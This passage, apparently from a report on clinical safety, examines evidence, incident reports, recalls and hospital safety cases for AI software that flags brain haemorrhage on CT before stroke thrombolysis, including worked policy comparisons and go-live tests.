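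*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter delays across a network of emergency departments, but three of the seven authors work for Avicenna.AI, which sells haemorrhage-detection software. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports average interpretation times of 11.9 minutes for the software and 70.9 minutes for radiologists. This second study did not compare patients treated with and without alerts, so it does not show that anyone received care sooner.

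Radiologists can take longer to read a scan when the software is wrong. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) covers 61,704 scans that radiologists read remotely for US veterans' hospitals. Weissflog and colleagues list the extra reading time as 1 minute 14 seconds when the software raised a false alarm and 1 minute 5 seconds when it missed a bleed. A head CT without blood takes about eight and a half minutes to read, according to figures in Khoruzhaya's study, so a false alarm adds roughly 15%. That delay is tolerable for one patient, but if most alerts are false, the delays can cancel the time saved elsewhere.

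The share of alerts that are false depends on how common bleeding is among the scans. If software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about one alert in six would be false when 22% of scans show blood, as in Savage's second phase. The share would be about one in four at the Swiss hospital's 14%, and more than half at the 4.5% in the Stockholm test.

Frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly. The Swiss radiologists had only about three false alarms a week and found them easy to dismiss, since many marked an old stroke or the site of an operation. An emergency doctor might find these harder to recognise. Seyam and colleagues suggest that a radiologist should confirm each alert before the system notifies other teams. This would spare the other teams most false alarms, but it could delay a correct warning until after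 the thrombolysis injection.

### Alerts for doctors without a radiologist

The software may help more when the alert goes to a doctor who has no specialist at hand. *Artificial Intelligence-based automated CT brain interpretation to accelerate treatment for acute stroke* (Chiramal, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 130-bed hospital in Assam, India, where non-specialists run the emergency room and radiologists report remotely. The program qER sent its findings to the doctors' phones. Median time from scan to treatment fell from 80 minutes in 72 stroke patients to 58.5 minutes in 102 later patients.

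Only six of these treatments were thrombolysis, one before the software was introduced and five afterwards. The rest were drugs such as aspirin, or mannitol to reduce swelling. The shorter times are plausible but uncertain, because the two periods were 19 months apart and the researchers, several of whom worked for the manufacturer, had to exclude 39% of the stroke patients, mostly because of missing treatment records.

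Chiramal and colleagues regard the software's negative predictive value of 97% as crucial for deciding on thrombolysis, and suggest that a scan negative for haemorrhage could help more patients receive the drug. But that value comes from all head scans, including those for injuries and headaches, and only 18% of these showed blood. Among the stroke patients in the study, 43% had a haemorrhage. If the software's sensitivity (89%) and specificity (99%) were the same in this group, about 8 of every 100 stroke patients it did not flag would have a haemorrhage. The true number may be lower, because bleeds that cause a stroke tend to be large and easier to detect. Using the software to rule out haemorrhage would still be especially dangerous at a hospital like this one, where haemorrhage is so common.

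### Trials of large vessel occlusion alerts

The nearest randomised evidence on treatment times comes from a trial of software that looks for large vessel occlusions. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports results from four stroke centres in the Houston area. Each centre switched on Viz.ai's alerts at a different time, in random order except that the academic centre went last. Because some centres had alerts while others did not yet, the trial could better separate the software's effect from general improvement over time.

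Among 243 patients who had a clot mechanically removed, the alerts brought the start of the procedure forward by 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2). They did not clearly speed up thrombolysis, where the estimated gain was 3.5 minutes (interval 9.1 minutes faster to 2.2 minutes slower).

This difference makes sense because removing a clot requires several teams to assemble, and Viz.ai's app lets them all see the images and message each other. Thrombolysis needs only a plain CT and a bedside decision, and these hospitals already gave it a median of 30 minutes after arrival. That left little waiting time for the app to remove, and the same would be true for a haemorrhage alert.

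Later non-randomised studies fit this pattern. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) followed 970 patients in western Sweden before and after the region introduced Brainomix's stroke software. The median time from CT to clot removal fell from 47 to 35 minutes, mainly because the smaller hospitals became faster, but patients' recovery did not measurably change.

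*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) found no faster transfer decisions and no change in time to thrombolysis at two Catalan hospitals that rely on remote neurologists. Clot removal started about 31 minutes sooner, but over the same period the hospitals went from scanning the arteries of 28% of transferred patients to 81%, so fewer needed another scan on arrival. Someone comparing only procedure times before and after the software was introduced could have attributed the whole gain to it.

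### Thrombolysis wrongly given or withheld

None of these studies counted how many patients wrongly received thrombolysis or wrongly went without it. Most of the haemorrhage studies recorded reports and waiting times. The Houston and Swedish studies included only patients who had a clot removed, so someone who received thrombolysis despite a visible haemorrhage but never had the procedure would not appear in them.

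Some of their figures are relevant to the question but not enough to answer it. In Houston, symptomatic bleeding followed treatment in 7 of 140 patients before the alerts were introduced and 2 of 103 afterwards, but nobody reread the pre-treatment scans to see whether any bleed was already there. In Sweden, the share of patients who received thrombolysis before clot removal fell from 35% to 27% over the three periods. A change in the mix of patients could explain this, and the published data do not show whether any false alarm led a doctor to withhold the drug.

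To measure both errors, experts would need to reread the first scan of every patient who received the drug and every otherwise eligible patient who did not. The experts should not see the software's output or know what treatment the patient had.

Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose doctors overlook a haemorrhage in 3 of every 1,000 patients they treat, roughly the rate implied by the Geneva residents' readings, and the software halves this to 1.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of treated patients needed in each group is about

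7.84 × (0.003 + 0.0015) / 0.0015² ≈ 16,000

where 7.84 is the standard factor for those two percentages. No single hospital could do this, but the US registry described in the first section recorded nearly 80,000 thrombolysis patients in about three years. Researchers could draw on a registry of that size if it also stored the scans, the software's output and the time at which each clinician saw it.

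### From the scanner to the drug

Until someone runs such a study, a hospital can at least test each step between the scanner and the injection. The failures below can occur even if the software is highly accurate.

**Sending the images.** The scanner may send the wrong series, such as one taken with dye, or nothing at all. In Catalonia, the software could not process the plain CT scans of five of 136 patients and never received the images of five others. In Houston, every hospital sent images to the server from the start of the trial but received no alerts until its activation date, so engineers could correct faults before anyone relied on the results.

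In Assam, the software's analysis took a median of 4 minutes, but uploading the scans took 12 because the internet connection was slow. When a radiographer had to upload scans by hand, some were delayed for hours. Speed also matters at well-equipped hospitals, because Swedish doctors give thrombolysis before or during the scans of the arteries and blood flow, so an alert that arrives ten minutes late may come after the injection.

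Staff may not notice a server outage, because a quiet night also produces no alerts. The Salzburg study described earlier had no software result for 35 of 530 scans because the system was unavailable.

A correct alert does not help if it goes to a doctor whose shift has ended. A message to the whole team can also fail if each person assumes somebody else has read it. Seyam's hospital introduced its software without a standard procedure for responding to alerts.

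Neurologists often read stroke scans themselves without waiting for a radiologist, and some do so on a phone, according to NPR Illinois' *OSF expands AI use to assess strokes*. This can save time if the phone shows the full set of images in a viewer approved for diagnosis, but relying on a compressed preview is unsafe because it may not show a thin bleed.

If no alert has arrived, a doctor deciding on treatment may take this as clearance and give the thrombolytic drug before anyone competent has read the scan. Laboratory experiments on automation bias give reason to expect this, and it can happen even when every part of the system works as designed.

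The example tests below use stored or simulated scans under a clearly marked test identity, so that no result can enter a real patient's record.

| Failure | Test before go-live | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong series sent | Send a test scan from every scanner with every head protocol, including one with dye and one with missing slices | The software analyses every suitable scan and reports the others as "not analysed" |
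| Queue delay | Send 20 scans within five minutes at the busiest time of day, then repeat on the slowest connection | Every result or warning arrives within three and a half minutes |
| Server outage | Disconnect the server during a stroke drill without telling the team | The screen shows that the software is unavailable, and the team reads the scan as usual |
| Alert to the wrong person | Send test alerts at shift changes, at night and at weekends, including one to a phone that is switched off | The doctor responsible for the patient acknowledges the alert, or it passes to a named deputy within two minutes |
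| Preview used for diagnosis | Give doctors a case in which a thin bleed shows on the full images but not on the preview | The viewer's log shows that every doctor opened the full images before deciding |
| Silence taken as clearance | Run one drill with a bleed that the software has missed and another with the software switched off | No doctor orders the drug before a competent reader has recorded a finding |

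The technical tests take little effort to repeat whenever the hospital changes a scanner, a network or a rota. The last two take more because they depend on people, who behave more carefully when they know someone is watching. The drills would give more realistic results if they were run unannounced during ordinary night shifts, with other staff free to look after real patients.

A few successful drills are weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for missed bleeds, 30 drills without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%. A single failure is more informative, because it shows that the protocol allows a doctor to give the drug just because the software raised no alert. The hospital could then change the order form so that nobody can release the drug until a named reader has entered a finding.

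## Incident reports, recalls and safety notices

Patients sometimes receive thrombolysis after a doctor has overlooked a haemorrhage on the scan. Coroners have investigated a few such deaths closely, and regulators collect short reports about device failures of every kind. Neither the investigations nor the reports show how often AI software contributes to this error.

### Thrombolysis after an overlooked haemorrhage

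In *Finding into Death without Inquest*, Coroner Jamieson describes the death of Reginald Benham, an 85-year-old man from Victoria, Australia. On 24 August 2019 his wife heard a thud and found him on the floor. He could not speak or move his right side, and he was bleeding from a cut near his right ear.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:00 | Benham reaches the hospital |
| 21:35 | Staff complete his brain scans |
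| 21:39 | Emergency doctors call a remote stroke neurologist, who considers the CT normal and recommends alteplase |
| 21:43 | A radiologist working for an outside company reads the CT and dictates a report of a small subarachnoid haemorrhage |
| 22:31 | The company sends the report to the hospital |
| 22:43 | A nursing student not involved in Benham's care opens the report |
| 22:45 | Staff start the alteplase |
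| 23:23 | The treating team, now aware of the report, calls the neurologist, who agrees that there is a bleed and advises stopping the drug |

Benham had an ischaemic stroke on the left side of his brain and, on the right side, a small bleed from the fall. The stroke explained his symptoms, and a scan of blood flow supported treating him quickly. He had received about half the alteplase when staff stopped it. A second CT showed a large haemorrhage, and he died the next evening. Jamieson found that the drug had caused the fatal bleeding, but could not determine whether Benham would have died of the stroke if he had not received it.

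The radiologist had seen the bleed 62 minutes before treatment began. The company's policy required a phone call about such a finding, but Jamieson found no evidence that a call was made. The hospital's protocol accepted a doctor's verbal reading of the scan, since written reports often arrive too late for stroke treatment. The phone call was therefore the main protection against the neurologist's error.

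Jamieson does not mention AI software. If the hospital had used a product that sent alerts within three and a half minutes, a warning could have arrived at about 21:39, as the doctors were calling the neurologist. But software often misses small subarachnoid bleeds. If it had missed this one, the lack of an alert would have seemed to confirm the neurologist's reading.

An earlier case report, *Haemorrhagic transformation of a recent silent cerebral infarct during thrombolytic stroke treatment* (Bruins Slot, Berge and Wardlaw, 2008), also involved a second abnormality. The patient had recently had a stroke without symptoms, with pinpoint bleeding in the damaged tissue, and that area bled further during thrombolysis. Bruins Slot and colleagues warn that even experienced teams can overlook another finding once they have seen an abnormality that explains the symptoms.

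A recent English case involved blood-thinning drugs rather than thrombolysis. Myers (2025), in *Kenneth Edwards*, reports that an 85-year-old man had a CT after a fall, which the outside company Medica read as showing no haemorrhage. The next morning he fell again in hospital and was scanned again. A nurse gave him two blood thinners five minutes before the result came back showing bleeding, and he died later that day. A hospital radiologist who reread the first scan found a thin subdural haemorrhage.

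Experts did not agree that the first reading was a mistake. According to Stockport NHS Foundation Trust's *Inquest into the death of Mr Kenneth Edwards* (2025), Medica maintained that the bleed was not visible enough to report and left its report unchanged. Several of the hospital's own consultants said they would have missed it too.

Some years earlier Lavis, then Medica's medical director, wrote in *Nighthawk* that Medica's urgent head CT service used qER to flag suspected haemorrhage. Neither Myers nor the hospital says whether qER analysed Edwards's scan. If it did, the public record does not show whether the software missed the bleed or the radiologist rejected a correct alert.

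### The FDA's letter about stroke software

In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about triage software for large vessel occlusion (*Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, 2022). Information from real-world use suggested that some clinicians might not know what the software was for. The agency feared that they would use it for diagnosis, or to check arteries it could not assess, and so miss an occlusion. It gave no figure for patients harmed.

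The FDA told clinicians never to use the software in place of an imaging physician's interpretation, and to remember that an unflagged scan may still show an occlusion. It also advised them to read the label or ask the manufacturer to find out which arteries their product was designed and tested to assess.

The same advice would also suit haemorrhage software, with types of bleed in place of arteries. But it relies on individual clinicians knowing and remembering the software's limits. The FDA did not ask hospitals to change their treatment protocols or to check whether staff had been treating unflagged scans as negative. Its July 2023 update to the letter added a study of how the software performs in practice but left the recommendations unchanged.

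### Adverse event reports

US manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%).

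The product code for triage software had only two reports, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. That code covers software for several conditions, so these reports may not concern haemorrhage or stroke.

Reports of injury are a small minority in other analyses too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 events, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death. The events involved only 36 of 691 devices. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 266 reports that classed 16% as actual harm and 4% as near misses.

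A report does not establish that the device caused the harm. Both deaths in Babic's data involved users of the glucose meter, and both reports described the death as unrelated to the device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits by two people who had strokes and blame the AI in a surgical navigation system. The system's owner replied that the FDA reports show only that the system was in use during the operations. With triage software, the patient's record may not even show that the software was in use.

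### Recalls

Under US device law, a recall can be either a correction or a removal from the market, so a company may recall software by repairing it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024. Radiology devices made up 30 of the 43 (70%), slightly less than their 77% share of all the devices.

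Standalone software, the group that includes haemorrhage triage tools, had a recall rate of 2.1%, compared with 12.1% for software combined with equipment. The lower rate is somewhat reassuring, because standalone software has no hardware to fail. But companies can fix software with routine updates, which recall databases do not count.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Manufacturers attributed 109 (60%) to diagnostic or measurement errors. The recall came within a year of clearance in 79 cases (43%), about twice the proportion for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Hospitals therefore have reason to watch newly cleared products especially closely.

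Studies disagree about how often users are at fault. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) report that software design was the recorded root cause of 68 of 162 recalls (42%) and user error of only two, although companies were still investigating 37. Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with use triggered recalls most often.

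The two studies measured different things. Ren's team counted reports of usage problems, whether or not they concerned the fault that led to the recall, and found them for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Chen's figures are the better guide to what manufacturers decided to fix, but a manufacturer has little reason to recall software just because doctors misunderstand what the absence of an alert means.

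In Ren's data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching adverse event report and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries searched. The search may have missed some matches because product names differed. Even so, a hospital that finds no reports about its software in these databases cannot conclude that the software has no known faults.

### Why few reports do not mean few failures

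There may be only two triage reports because most of the software's misses should do no harm if a competent reader interprets every scan before treatment. Misses are much more common than reports of them. In three months in Geneva, the software missed 53 haemorrhages, and the residents found 47 of them. If the software had been in clinical use, those 47 would have been near misses, which staff seldom report.

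A rough calculation suggests that harmful misses also go unreported. If 3 haemorrhages were overlooked per 1,000 treated patients, the rate assumed in the previous section, about 240 patients in the US registry would have received the drug despite a visible bleed in about three years. If software had analysed a quarter of those scans (an invented share) and missed half the bleeds, as it did with the bleeds that residents missed in Geneva, it would have missed bleeds in about 30 of these patients, compared with two reports about triage software of any kind. The true number could be several times higher or lower.

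The gap exists partly because investigators naturally focus on the person who read the scan. Jamieson examined the neurologist's error and the missing phone call, and the Stockport hospital discussed its case at a meeting about difficult readings. An investigator who classes an event as a reading error has no obvious reason to ask what the software displayed.

Bleeding is also a known complication of thrombolysis, so a death may not prompt anyone to reread the first scan. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Margaret Crooks* records the death of a woman who met the criteria for thrombolysis and then had a large brain haemorrhage. The coroner attributed her death to complications of treatment. If a doctor overlooked a small bleed on another patient's scan and that patient died after treatment, the death certificate could list the same two causes, haemorrhage and thrombolysis.

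An alert leaves a record that someone can find later, but when the software misses a bleed, there may be no trace of the miss in the patient's notes. Even the software's records may not show whether it analysed the scan.

Reporting rules are better suited to equipment that breaks than to software that is sometimes wrong. A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. But a product with a stated sensitivity of 90% should miss about one haemorrhage in ten even when it works as designed, so a single miss does not look like a malfunction. If it missed 20 of 100 haemorrhages, something would probably be wrong, since chance alone would produce 20 or more misses in only about one in 500 such groups. Babic and colleagues point out that this kind of failure can be seen only across many patients, while the FDA's system collects reports about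 individual events.

The rules cover deaths and serious injuries due to user error or poor labelling. A hospital could therefore report a death that occurred because a doctor took the absence of an alert as clearance to give thrombolysis, but only if someone had discovered the cause.

Report counts also don't show how many times people used the device. Ten reports about software that analysed a million scans would be less worrying than two about software that analysed a thousand. Many reports are incomplete. In Babic's data, 32% lacked the date of the event and none gave its location, so researchers could not connect a cluster of errors to a particular hospital.

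### What a hospital would need to log

To investigate a missed bleed, a hospital needs to know what the software did with that scan and what each clinician saw. For every scan, it should keep the software's version, score, threshold and result, including any failure to analyse the images. It should also record when the result became available, who opened it, what the doctor first found on the scan, and when staff gave the drug.

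The version number matters because products change often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. A hospital that did not record versions could mistake errors caused by a fault in the latest version for random errors spread over several years.

By comparing these records regularly, the hospital could find events that staff had not reported:

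| Event | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The software missed a bleed that the doctor found | Compare positive radiology reports with unflagged scans |
| The doctor missed or rejected a bleed that the software found | Have an expert review flagged scans with negative reports |
| Both missed the bleed | Have an expert reread the first scan of every patient given thrombolysis |
| The software returned no result | Compare the scanner's list of head CTs with the software's log |
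| Staff gave the drug before anyone had read the scan | Compare the time of the drug with the time of the first recorded finding |

*Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, an Australian audit, compared the results of Aidoc's software on 2,916 head CT scans with the scans' reports. It found 20 scans that the software had flagged but the reports had called negative. A neuroradiologist judged that nine of these showed blood. Five were bleeds that a separate report had described or that doctors would expect after surgery, and the other four needed explaining. Reviewing 20 scans takes little work, but it cannot find a bleed that both the software and the radiologist missed.

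Blinded rereading of every thrombolysis patient's first scan would fill that gap. The median US hospital has about 23 such patients a year, so at eight and a half minutes a scan, the rereading would take a radiologist a little over three hours a year.

At the rate assumed above, one such hospital would find an overlooked bleed about once in 14 years. A hundred hospitals that pooled their reviews would find about seven a year, and could check their logs to see what the software had displayed each time. They could also track rates of harm and near misses per exposure, for instance per 1,000 scans analysed, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest. These rates cannot be calculated from the FDA's database.

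## How a hospital builds the safety case before go-live

Logs and audits reveal errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Before switching the alerts on, a hospital can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe for a stated use in that hospital. To write one, staff have to decide what a missing alert will mean to a doctor who is about to give thrombolysis.

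### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three linked parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts people can check, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case also needs a context, which states where and for whom the claim holds, and a list of the doubts that could defeat the claim.

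Suppose a hospital claims that every alert reaches the stroke doctor within three and a half minutes. The context is one version of the software, on two named scanners, at any hour. The evidence is a log of 200 test alerts that all arrived in time, and the argument is that test alerts travel through the same network and phones as real ones. One doubt is that engineers sent all 200 on weekday mornings. Until somebody repeats the test at night, the evidence supports the claim only for those hours.

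### A precedent from prostate cancer

Published safety cases for diagnostic AI in hospitals are rare. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Paige Prostate Suite, which marks and grades suspected cancer on digital images of biopsy slides. The safety case covers one of the three NHS trusts that were trying the software.

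The team first mapped the route from biopsy to diagnosis, including the computer systems involved. For each flow of information, they asked what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards, including a missed cancer, a false alarm and a late result. They rated the probability and severity of each hazard, listed its controls, and arranged the results as a tree of claims. The top claim is that sufficient controls are in place, and each lower claim links a cause of harm to its controls.

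The map showed that a result could have come back to the wrong patient, because the hospital removed patients' identities from the slides before sending them to the software. The manufacturer could not easily have foreseen this risk. The hospital's IT staff prevented such mix-ups by creating a unique link for each patient. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also recommends examining the whole system around an AI tool.

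A stroke hospital could copy this method but would need its own ratings. Jia and colleagues rated a late result as negligible because pathologists can report without the software. A haemorrhage alert that arrives after the injection is too late, and a doctor who mistook the delay for a negative result may already have harmed the patient. They rated a missed cancer as improbable, and further laboratory tests may still reveal it. A missed haemorrhage could hardly be rated improbable if the software misses one bleed in ten. On their scale, a fatal hazard of medium probability is a major risk, which the hospital must reduce.

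They also judged that an early result was not a plausible hazard, but before thrombolysis it is one, because a doctor who sees "no haemorrhage suspected" before opening the scan may search it less carefully. Paige's pathology software avoids this by hiding its result until the pathologist clicks a button.

The published safety case is more useful as an example of structure than of evidence, because its lowest-level claims are labelled "to be developed" where the evidence should be. The team also lacked the data to measure how often each hazard occurred or how often pathologists corrected the software. Two of the seven researchers had worked for Paige.

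### What the NHS standards require

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, hospitals must then assess the risks of using the system in their own setting and produce a safety case. This division makes sense for haemorrhage software because the manufacturer knows how the algorithm fails but does not know who reads scans overnight at a given hospital.

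NHS England lists the 2018 versions of both standards as active. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

Health bodies need only "have regard to" the current NHS clinical risk management standards, which means they must consider them and have a good reason for departing from them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* overstates this duty when it tells developers that the guidance is legally required. Since July 2025 the law has allowed for a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

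The review also included 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but they found gaps in the coverage of AI and of monitoring after launch, and thought the checks on compliance were too weak. A hospital could therefore produce a document that satisfies DCB0160 on paper without anyone outside the hospital testing its argument.

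### A specimen case for one hospital

The specimen is for an invented English hospital that scans 600 patients a year for suspected stroke and gives thrombolysis to 60. At night an emergency doctor reads the scan first, and a remote radiologist can give an opinion within 20 minutes. The hospital wants to add haemorrhage alerts, and makes this claim:

*Adding haemorrhage alerts does not raise the rate of thrombolysis in patients who are bleeding.*

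The context has to specify the software version, the scanners, the readers on each shift and the patients the label excludes. It should also include the hospital's thrombolysis rate, because rates vary widely between hospitals. *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome* found that the share of stroke patients who received thrombolysis ranged from 5.9% to 39.2% across 118 hospitals in the UK stroke registry.

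The claim compares the new service with the old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that such comparisons are common for AI systems, but that many of the human or automated systems used as the baseline have no formal certification. If doctors at this hospital already miss too many bleeds, the claim could be true and the service still unsafe. The hospital could also satisfy the claim by treating nobody, so it needs a second claim, that the alerts delay or prevent treatment for no more than a stated number of patients without a haemorrhage.

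The hospital can't prove the main claim by counting cases. If doctors overlook a bleed in 3 of every 1,000 patients they treat, the rate assumed in earlier sections, this hospital would see one such case about every five and a half years. Its argument has to rest on three supporting claims instead:

1. A competent reader records a finding from the full images before anyone gives the drug.
2. Readers find at least as many haemorrhages with the software as they did without it.
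3. When the software is late, unavailable or newly updated, patients receive the same care as before.

The hazards below could make one of these claims false, or break the second claim about delay.

| Hazard | Evidence the hospital can collect | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a bleed and the doctor takes the lack of an alert as reassurance | Local miss rate, drills with a missed bleed | The size of this effect on head CT is unknown |
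| The doctor sees a negative result before reading the scan | Times at which each doctor opened the images and the result | The log does not show how carefully anyone looked |
| The alert arrives after the injection | Timed tests from every scanner, day and night | Rare network faults may not appear in tests |
| The doctor rejects a correct alert | Expert review of flagged scans with negative reports | One hospital has few such cases |
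| A false alarm delays or prevents treatment | Alerts counted in shadow mode, radiologists' response times | Records may not say why a doctor withheld the drug |
| A result goes to the wrong patient | Test identities sent through the whole chain | Later IT changes may create new faults |
| An update changes which bleeds the software misses | The same test scans run on both versions | There are few scans of each type of bleed |
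| The bleed does not show on CT | None from the software | Neither the doctor nor the software can see it |

The last hazard exists with or without the alerts, so it does not weaken the main claim. *Computed tomography-negative symptomatic intracerebral hemorrhage* describes a patient whose early CT showed no bleeding although MRI indicated a haemorrhage. The hospital should still list the hazard, so that nobody presents a clear CT scan as proof that a patient is not bleeding.

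The second supporting claim is the weakest. Reading experiments have found that doctors miss fewer haemorrhages overall with software, but in breast screening, readers missed more cancers when the software had missed them. How much this matters for thrombolysis depends on how doctors are meant to respond to an alert, or the lack of one, under the hospital's protocol.

### Three policies for the same alert

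Under the first policy, an alert halts treatment until a qualified reader, such as the remote radiologist, decides whether there is a bleed. Under the second, an alert is only advice, and the emergency doctor looks at the scan again and then decides alone. If there is no alert, care proceeds as it would without the tool. The emergency doctor reads every scan under both of these policies. Under the third, staff can give the drug without anyone reading the scan if there is no alert, and flagged scans go to the qualified reader.

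The comparison uses 1,000 patients who would qualify for thrombolysis if they were not bleeding. Most of the figures are assumptions, some of them carried over from the invented example in the first section:

- 100 of the 1,000 patients have a haemorrhage. The software flags 90 of them and raises false alarms on 45 of the other 900.
- The emergency doctor alone overlooks 5 of the 100 haemorrhages. The software flags 3 of those 5, a share between those found in Geneva and Stockholm.
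- The qualified reader takes 20 minutes to reply and is always right.
- When an alert is only advice, the second look takes 2 minutes. The doctor accepts 2 of the 3 correct alerts on overlooked bleeds, and wrongly accepts 5 of the 45 false alarms.
- When silence releases the drug, unflagged patients receive it 2 minutes sooner. The saving is small because the doctor still has to wait for the software to finish.

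To add up the harms, the hospital needs a common unit, which here is healthy life lost. Consultant360's *Stroke Treatment* describes a study of 2,258 patients in Australia and Finland, which estimated that each minute saved before thrombolysis gives an average of 1.8 extra days of healthy life (95% prediction interval 0.9 to 2.7). The calculation assumes that a bleeding patient given the drug loses five years of healthy life, though no trial has measured this harm. It assumes that a patient wrongly denied the drug loses 1.3 years, the same as if treatment were delayed from two hours after onset to 6.3 hours, when the estimated benefit reaches zero.

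| Policy | Bleeding patients given the drug | Other patients denied it | Total minutes lost | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| An alert halts treatment | 2 | 0 | 900 | 14 |
| Silence changes nothing | 3 | 5 | 80 | 22 |
| Silence releases the drug | 10 | 0 | 810 saved | 46 |

For the first policy, the sum is 2 × 5 years for the bleeding patients plus 900 × 1.8 days (4.4 years) for the false alarms.

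Halting treatment until the radiologist replies does better here than leaving the doctor to decide alone, because the doctor wrongly accepts some false alarms, and a patient who never receives the drug loses far more than one who waits 20 minutes. The wait may also do less harm than the table assumes. If the software had wrongly flagged the 70-year-old woman's scan at 21:36, the radiologist would have replied by 21:56, still eight minutes before her planned injection.

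The advantage disappears if false alarms are frequent. With these figures, the first policy is better than no software only if the software's specificity is above about 83%. At the 74% found in the Danish test, the policy would do more harm than good unless the radiologist replied much faster.

The main claim also depends on doctors continuing to read unflagged scans carefully. The software misses 10 haemorrhages, and doctors normally find 8 of them. If the lack of a flag made doctors less careful and they overlooked more than 3 of those 8, the hospital would give thrombolysis to more patients with haemorrhages than it did before, and the main claim would be false. If doctors' sensitivity fell as steeply as it did among the breast-screening readers, they would miss 3.6 more haemorrhages. The effect may be much smaller for head CT, but the hospital cannot assume so.

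Treating the absence of an alert as clearance to give the drug is the worst policy in the table because it saves so little time. If it saved 15 minutes for each unflagged patient, the benefit would outweigh the harm to the ten bleeding patients, and the policy would be the best. It would match the policy of halting treatment on an alert if it saved about nine and a half minutes per unflagged patient. This break-even point rises to 19 minutes if treating a bleeding patient takes away ten healthy years, or if each minute saved adds only 0.9 days of healthy life. Each further haemorrhage that the software missed would raise it by a little over a minute.

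A hospital where patients routinely wait 15 minutes for their scan to be read therefore has a good argument for using the tool to rule out haemorrhage. But it could recover much of that time by arranging faster remote reading, without giving the drug to more bleeding patients. Faster reading speeds up treatment only if everything else is ready.

Giving the drug whenever the tool raises no alert cannot support the example safety claim, however much time it saves, because it doubles the number of patients with a brain haemorrhage who are treated. To adopt this policy, a hospital would have to claim instead that the time saved outweighs the extra deaths, and it would need a product authorised and tested for ruling out haemorrhage. The example hospital instead uses an order form that blocks the drug until a named reader has entered a finding.

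### Testing and training before go-live

In their practice parameter for imaging AI, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine advise departments to test software on local data and to agree the pass marks beforehand. In the calculation above, the first policy needs a specificity above 83%, so the hospital might set a pass mark of 90% to leave a margin.

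The retrospective test uses scans from the hospital's archive. About 54 of the specimen hospital's suspected-stroke patients have a haemorrhage each year, so four years of scans would provide roughly 200 cases. Recent scans without a haemorrhage are easy to add. The hospital can use the difficult scans described earlier to test how the software handles rarer bleeds.

Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester used a similar method for chest X-rays, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. They measured sensitivity on 1,282 past X-rays from patients with lung cancer, then ran the software in shadow mode on 13,802 consecutive X-rays to see how many it would flag. One setting caught 90.8% of the cancers and flagged 10.8% of the consecutive X-rays, while another caught 97.3% but flagged 37.9%. The trusts chose a setting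 between the two.

This method gives quick results for a rare finding, but the Manchester set included only cancers where the original report had described an abnormality. Searching a stroke hospital's archive for reported haemorrhages would likewise leave out those that radiologists overlooked, so the hospital should add any that were found on a later scan.

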